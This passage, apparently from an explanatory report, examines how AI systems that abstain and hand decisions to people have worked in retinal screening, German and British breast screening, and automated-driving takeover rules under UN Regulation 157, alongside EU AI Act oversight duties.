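- intervene or stop the system safely

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The later date applies to AI in products that already need a safety assessment under other EU laws, which would normally include software that screens retinal photographs.

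A reject option meets only part of Article 14. It gives a person the 200 photographs the software declined, but the article also covers the 800 answers that went out automatically. Somebody must be able to notice when those answers are going wrong, reverse one when a clinic questions it, and stop the software.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that people are unable to perform the oversight such policies expect of them, and that the policies then lend legitimacy to faulty systems. The handover experiments support the first claim. Bondi's participants did worse than chance when the software misled them, and Jabbour's clinicians missed more disease even after confirming that they understood what an abstention meant. Article 14 asks for awareness of bias, but people who are aware of a bias may still fail to resist it.

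The article places the duty on the design of the system as well as on the person, so a provider could try to show that its handover works. But it doesn't specify how many errors an overseer has to catch. The screening service could set its own standard by occasionally giving graders a photograph with a known diagnosis and a wrong answer from the software, and counting how often they overrule the software.

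## How abstention has worked in medical screening and automated driving

Researchers have studied software that abstains in eye clinics and breast screening programmes, and regulators have written detailed rules for cars that hand control back to a driver. For each system, it helps to know what triggers abstention, who takes over, how often this happens, and how it affects errors and workload.

### Eye screening in Thailand

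The closest real counterpart to the invented retinal service is a Google system that looks for diabetic eye disease. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed its use and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. The fieldwork took place in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. Thailand had around 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retinal specialists. Before the software arrived, a nurse assessed each photograph and then sent it to an ophthalmologist. Beede and colleagues found that some nurses could read the photographs better than others.

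The software abstained when it rated a photograph ungradable. Its rejector was separated, because it depended on the photograph's quality, not the classifier's confidence. The rejections created extra work for nurses and extra travel for patients.

The running example's review cost of 1 unit covers only the grader's time, not the patient's travel. A healthy patient who travels to a hospital because of a blurred photograph has a needless appointment, just as after a false alarm, which costs 10 units. If nobody can read the photograph, the best estimate of the patient's chance of disease is the average for all patients, about 6%, so clearing the patient has an expected cost of 6 units. If the trip costs 8, the cost-based rule clears patients whose eyes nobody has examined, which defeats the purpose of screening. Avoiding the trip is another reason to retake a poor photograph while the patient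 is still at the clinic.

A quality filter can also be too strict with images that show disease. A blurred photograph may be useless for ruling out disease but still show a large bleed clearly. A service could require a sharper photograph to clear a patient than to flag disease, just as it uses different probability thresholds for the two decisions.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a larger study that followed the Thai fieldwork, covers 7,651 patients screened in Thailand's national programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The clinics referred 2,412 of them, or 31.5%. That figure combines patients with signs of disease, ungradable photographs or poor eyesight, so it can't serve as a reject rate. If clinics met the health ministry's goal of screening 60% of Thailand's diabetics each year and referred the same share to retinal specialists, each specialist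 would receive about 4,250 patients a year.

The software's accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%. Specialists also read every photograph as a safety measure, so the study couldn't show whether the software saved them any work. A commentary on the study, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, lists this among the open questions, along with whether software is more objective than people in deciding which photographs are ungradable.

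### Breast screening in Germany

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays independently. If either sees something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study that added software to this process at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The analysis covers 461,818 women and 119 radiologists.

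The software used one model tuned to miss few cancers and another tuned to raise few false alarms. Engineers set the thresholds on earlier German data so that about 60% of examinations would count as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious. The radiologist saw the "normal" tag immediately. For a highly suspicious examination, the radiologist first read the images without help. The software showed a warning and marked the region only if the radiologist had found nothing. It made no prediction for the remaining examinations.

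The AI group consisted of 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the software's viewer. The software tagged 59.4% of their examinations as normal and found 1.5% highly suspicious, so it abstained on about 39%, twice the reject rate in the running example. But radiologists read all the examinations, so when the software abstained, they only lost its hint.

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group after statistical adjustment, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

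Most of the gain probably came from the warnings. The software triggered a warning for 3,959 examinations and displayed it for 2,233. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077, and 204 of those women had cancer. That is 0.78 per 1,000 women in the AI group, against a total gain of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. This may be slightly too strong, because a second radiologist also read each examination and might have flagged some of them. Either way, the extra cancers came from the examinations the software was most confident about. Abstaining may still have helped by withholding unreliable predictions from radiologists on the other 39%, but the study had no comparison group that saw a prediction for every examination.

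Another concern is that the "normal" tags may make radiologists look less carefully. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged normal in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000), and 25 among the 107,164 that the software had classed as normal in the control group (2.3 per 10,000). The lower rate in the AI group is consistent with less careful reading, but the cancer counts are small and the groups differ in other ways. In the AI group, the median reading time was 16 seconds for an examination with the tag and 30 seconds for one without a prediction.

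Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the software had cleared every examination it tagged as normal without a radiologist. Radiologists would have read 56.7% fewer examinations, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower. This calculation most resembles a real reject option, with the software deciding easy cases and people deciding the rest. However, the only missed cancers it includes are those that radiologists found among the tagged examinations. Cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed would appear later, between screening rounds or at the next one, and Eisemann and colleagues planned to look for them in a follow-up of two to three years.

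The actual effect on workload is unknown. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations with a "normal" tag and 67 seconds on the others, but normal images are quicker to read with or without a tag, and the study couldn't measure reading times in the control group.

### What the lack of randomisation leaves open

Radiologists in PRAIM chose for each examination whether to use the software's viewer. Some used it for examinations the software had tagged normal, then switched to their old viewer for the rest, partly because the new one at first couldn't zoom into all four images at once. The control group therefore received more of the difficult examinations, and Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their original analysis plan.

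They instead gave more weight to examinations that could plausibly have ended up in either group, judging by which radiologists read them and whether the software had classed them as normal. The weighting changed the results considerably:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
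| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment roughly doubled the gain in detection, from 8% to 18%, and changed the recall rate from 16% higher to slightly lower. Some adjustment was necessary, since the raw figures compare different radiologists reading different mixtures of images. But the conclusions now depend on the weights capturing everything that influenced the radiologists' choices. Adding the women's age, breast density and screening history didn't change the detection result, which is reassuring. Eisemann and colleagues also ran the analysis with a placebo in place of the software, which should have shown no effect. It showed an increase of 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. They conclude that no bias remains, but an interval that wide can't rule out a bias of several percentage points.

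Even if PRAIM had been randomised, the follow-up would still have been necessary. The extra cancers came to one per 1,000 women, of which 0.6 per 1,000 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are confined to the milk ducts and may never cause harm. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. If many of the additional findings would never have made anyone ill, some women had treatment they didn't need.

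Eisemann and colleagues summarise a randomised trial, MASAI, in which software determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination. The reported detection rate was 20% higher, with an interval from about 0% to 50%, and recalls rose from 2.0% to 2.2%. In another study, ScreenTrustCAD, software replaced one of the two radiologists and detection rose by 4%. Both results support using software in breast screening, but neither study tested a classifier that abstains.

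Two retrospective projects divided cases between software and clinicians. In work by Leibig and others, which Eisemann and colleagues cite, software decided the clear cases and left the uncertain ones to radiologists. The combination did better than either alone. CoDoC, which Google researchers presented in 2023, learned from past cases when to rely on the software and when on the clinician. It is a form of learning to defer, whereas PRAIM's thresholds depended only on the software's scores. Both projects reused judgments that clinicians had made in ordinary work, so neither shows how clinicians decide when they know the software has left a case to them.

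### A threshold that no longer fitted

A newer British study shows how a threshold can fail even when the software still works. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system on past examinations of 115,973 women from five screening services. They then ran it at 12 sites in London, where its answers had no effect on patients.

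For the silent test, Kelly and colleagues set the initial threshold using older data. In the first two weeks, the software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After they reset the threshold, the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%, compared with 4.7% for the human readers at both services.

The software still ranked images as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both the old and the new data. Only the scale of the scores had shifted between 2016 and 2023. Moving a threshold can correct this kind of error, but the first attempt at the second service left the software flagging twice as many women as the human reader did. Kelly and colleagues also report that recall rates varied so much from week to week that a drift would be hard to spot. In the older data, recall also differed by X-ray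 machine, with the software recalling 6.3% of women imaged on one model and 10.9% of those imaged on its successor.

This system also abstains, but because it can't process an examination rather than because its confidence is low. The examination may fall outside the system's intended use, or there may be a technical fault, and in either case two people read it. Replacing one of the two readers for every woman would have halved the number of human readings before arbitration. In the simulation it fell by 46.4%, from 249,916 to 133,943, which implies that about 9,000 of 125,000 women, or 7%, still needed a second human reader. A screening service that plans its staffing around the software has to keep enough readers for these women, and for days when a fault stops the software altogether.

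Total reading time in the simulation fell by 32%, but readings by arbitration panels, which settle disagreements, rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Some services allow radiographers, who take the images, to do ordinary readings but not arbitration, so a larger share of the remaining work there falls to the scarcer staff who can arbitrate.

### Asking a driver to take over

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) governs cars that keep themselves in a lane for long periods without driver input. Drivers may use the system only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation came into force in January 2021 (United Nations, 2020) and originally limited such cars to 60 km/h. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022).

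The regulation calls the request to take over a transition demand. The handover works as follows:

1. The car asks the driver to take over. Before an event it knows about, such as its motorway exit, it must ask early enough that it could still stop in time if nobody responded. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem.
2. The car keeps driving while it waits, and may slow down. It turns off any film or game on its own screens, and must make the request more insistent after 4 seconds at the latest.
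3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, at the earliest 10 seconds after the request started. It turns on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared. It should stop in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane.
4. The car stays where it is until a person drives it away.

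After a severe fault, the car may skip the wait and begin the manoeuvre immediately.

The regulation also addresses the problem in the 2016 Tesla crash, where the driver was supposed to be the safeguard but wasn't watching. The car must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available, using at least two signs such as blinking or head movement. If it can't confirm this, it warns the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand.

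These times translate into long distances. The table assumes that the car keeps a constant speed until the manoeuvre begins:

| Speed | Travelled in the first 4 seconds | Travelled in 10 seconds | Braking distance | Total to standstill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 67 m | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 130 km/h | 144 m | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

At 130 km/h, the car needs more than half a kilometre to request help, wait for a response that doesn't come, and stop gently. That is manageable before a motorway exit, because the exit's location is known in advance. But if the car detects a stationary object 200 metres ahead, it will reach the object in 5.5 seconds, before the 10-second wait is over. Stopping with a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared takes 130 metres, so the car must start braking within about two seconds or brake harder later.

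The regulation defines an imminent collision as one that gentler braking can't prevent. In that case, the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre by itself, with full braking if necessary. The driver can override the system at any time, but the car must not depend on the driver to do so.

### Why seconds change the handover

A photograph rejected by a screening classifier doesn't change, so the grader can study it, compare it with others, ask a colleague or wait until the next day to read it. A driver taking over from an automated car has to work out what the system could not handle while the situation keeps changing and the car is travelling at up to 36 metres per second.

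Varshney and Alemzadeh noted that manual examination takes time. As the regulation shows, the car therefore needs a safe action of its own whenever the driver is too slow. This removes much of the advantage of a reject option. The retinal software can be useless on infant eyes and still be safe as long as it recognises them, but a car that recognises an unfamiliar situation still has to drive through it or stop in it.

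A quick takeover doesn't necessarily mean that the driver is ready to drive. An experimenter can easily measure the interval between the request and the driver's first touch of the wheel, but a driver who has been reading may grab the wheel quickly and still not know which lanes are free. The regulation partly addresses this problem. When a driver takes the wheel in response to a request, the car may hand over control only if it also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance by looking at the road ahead or the mirrors. However, where drivers look is only indirect evidence of what they have understood. The 10 seconds are also only the minimum wait before the car starts to stop, and don't measure how long drivers need to take over.

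A car also can't abstain as often as the retinal service, which can reject one photograph in five. If a car's software judged the scene ten times a second and passed one judgement in 10,000 to the driver, it would interrupt the driver about every 17 minutes, usually for something that had resolved itself before the driver looked up. A car has to handle most uncertainty in other ways, such as slowing down to get a better view. The National Academies add that if an unfamiliar object looks capable of moving, the car should give it a very wide margin.

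The National Academies also point out that a car needs a detector for the conditions it was designed for, such as daylight and good weather, so that it can refuse to operate outside them. If that detector relies on machine learning, it will make mistakes too. Regulation 157 requires the car to recognise every situation in which it must hand back control, and a learned detector can't fully meet that requirement. For example, if it mistakes fog for a clear road, the car will not hand back control.

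### The rules of 2026

In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), the rules take effect in January 2027 and require manufacturers to test their systems rigorously, submit their safety management to audits, monitor vehicles in use and record data.

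The requirements for what a car should do when nobody takes over were still changing late in the process. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists changes to these fallback requirements between the April draft and the final version in June. On 1 October, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a further amendment, which GlobalAutoRegs also lists. It would require the system to cancel the handover if the person isn't suitably engaged when the time for it runs out, and to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as parked. Several governments asked for this within four months of the final version, which suggests that the adopted text isn't clear enough on the point.

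The same proposal would let the system refuse to hand over control and continue driving if a person tries to take over but isn't ready. The system would have to tell the person why. On a motorway, handing control to someone who is half asleep may be more dangerous than letting the system keep driving.

### Comparing the cases

| | Thai eye clinics | PRAIM | British breast screening | Regulation 157 |
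|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Poor photograph | Score between two thresholds | Unsuitable examination or technical fault | Known or unexpected event, fault, unavailable driver |
| Who takes over | Nurse or specialist | Two radiologists, who read everything anyway | A second human reader | Driver, or the car itself by stopping |
| How often | Part of the 31.5% referred for any reason | 39% of examinations | About 7% of women | The regulation sets no rate |
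| Effect on errors | Not separated from the rest of the system | More cancers found, probably through the warnings | Simulated only | A rule, with no outcomes attached |
| Effect on workload | Extra work and travel | Not measured against a control group | 32% less reading time in simulation, more arbitration | Driver must stay available |

Only PRAIM used a threshold on a confidence score, the method that most of the theory concerns. The other systems abstain because of a property of the input or the state of the equipment. Designers of real systems seem to find these triggers easier to define and explain, and a nurse can act on "this photograph is too dark" but not on a probability of 0.6. Like any separated rejector, however, these triggers miss the classifier's mistakes.

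In both medical screening and automated driving, much of the burden of abstaining also falls on people outside the team that sets the threshold. Thai patients had to make extra trips, and drivers have to stay ready to take over driving they have otherwise handed to the car. A designer who counts only the reviewer's time will set the reject rate too high.

To measure the effect of abstention alone, researchers must vary it while keeping everything else the same. Jabbour and colleagues did this with written cases by hiding bad predictions from half of their clinicians. A breast screening programme could do it by randomly assigning examinations to software that always gives a prediction or to the same software with a reject option. If the difference in cancer detection were as large as the whole effect in PRAIM (5.7 against 6.7 cancers per 1,000), the trial would need about 97,000 women in each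 group to have an 80% chance of finding it. Abstention alone probably has a smaller effect, and half the difference would require roughly four times as many women.
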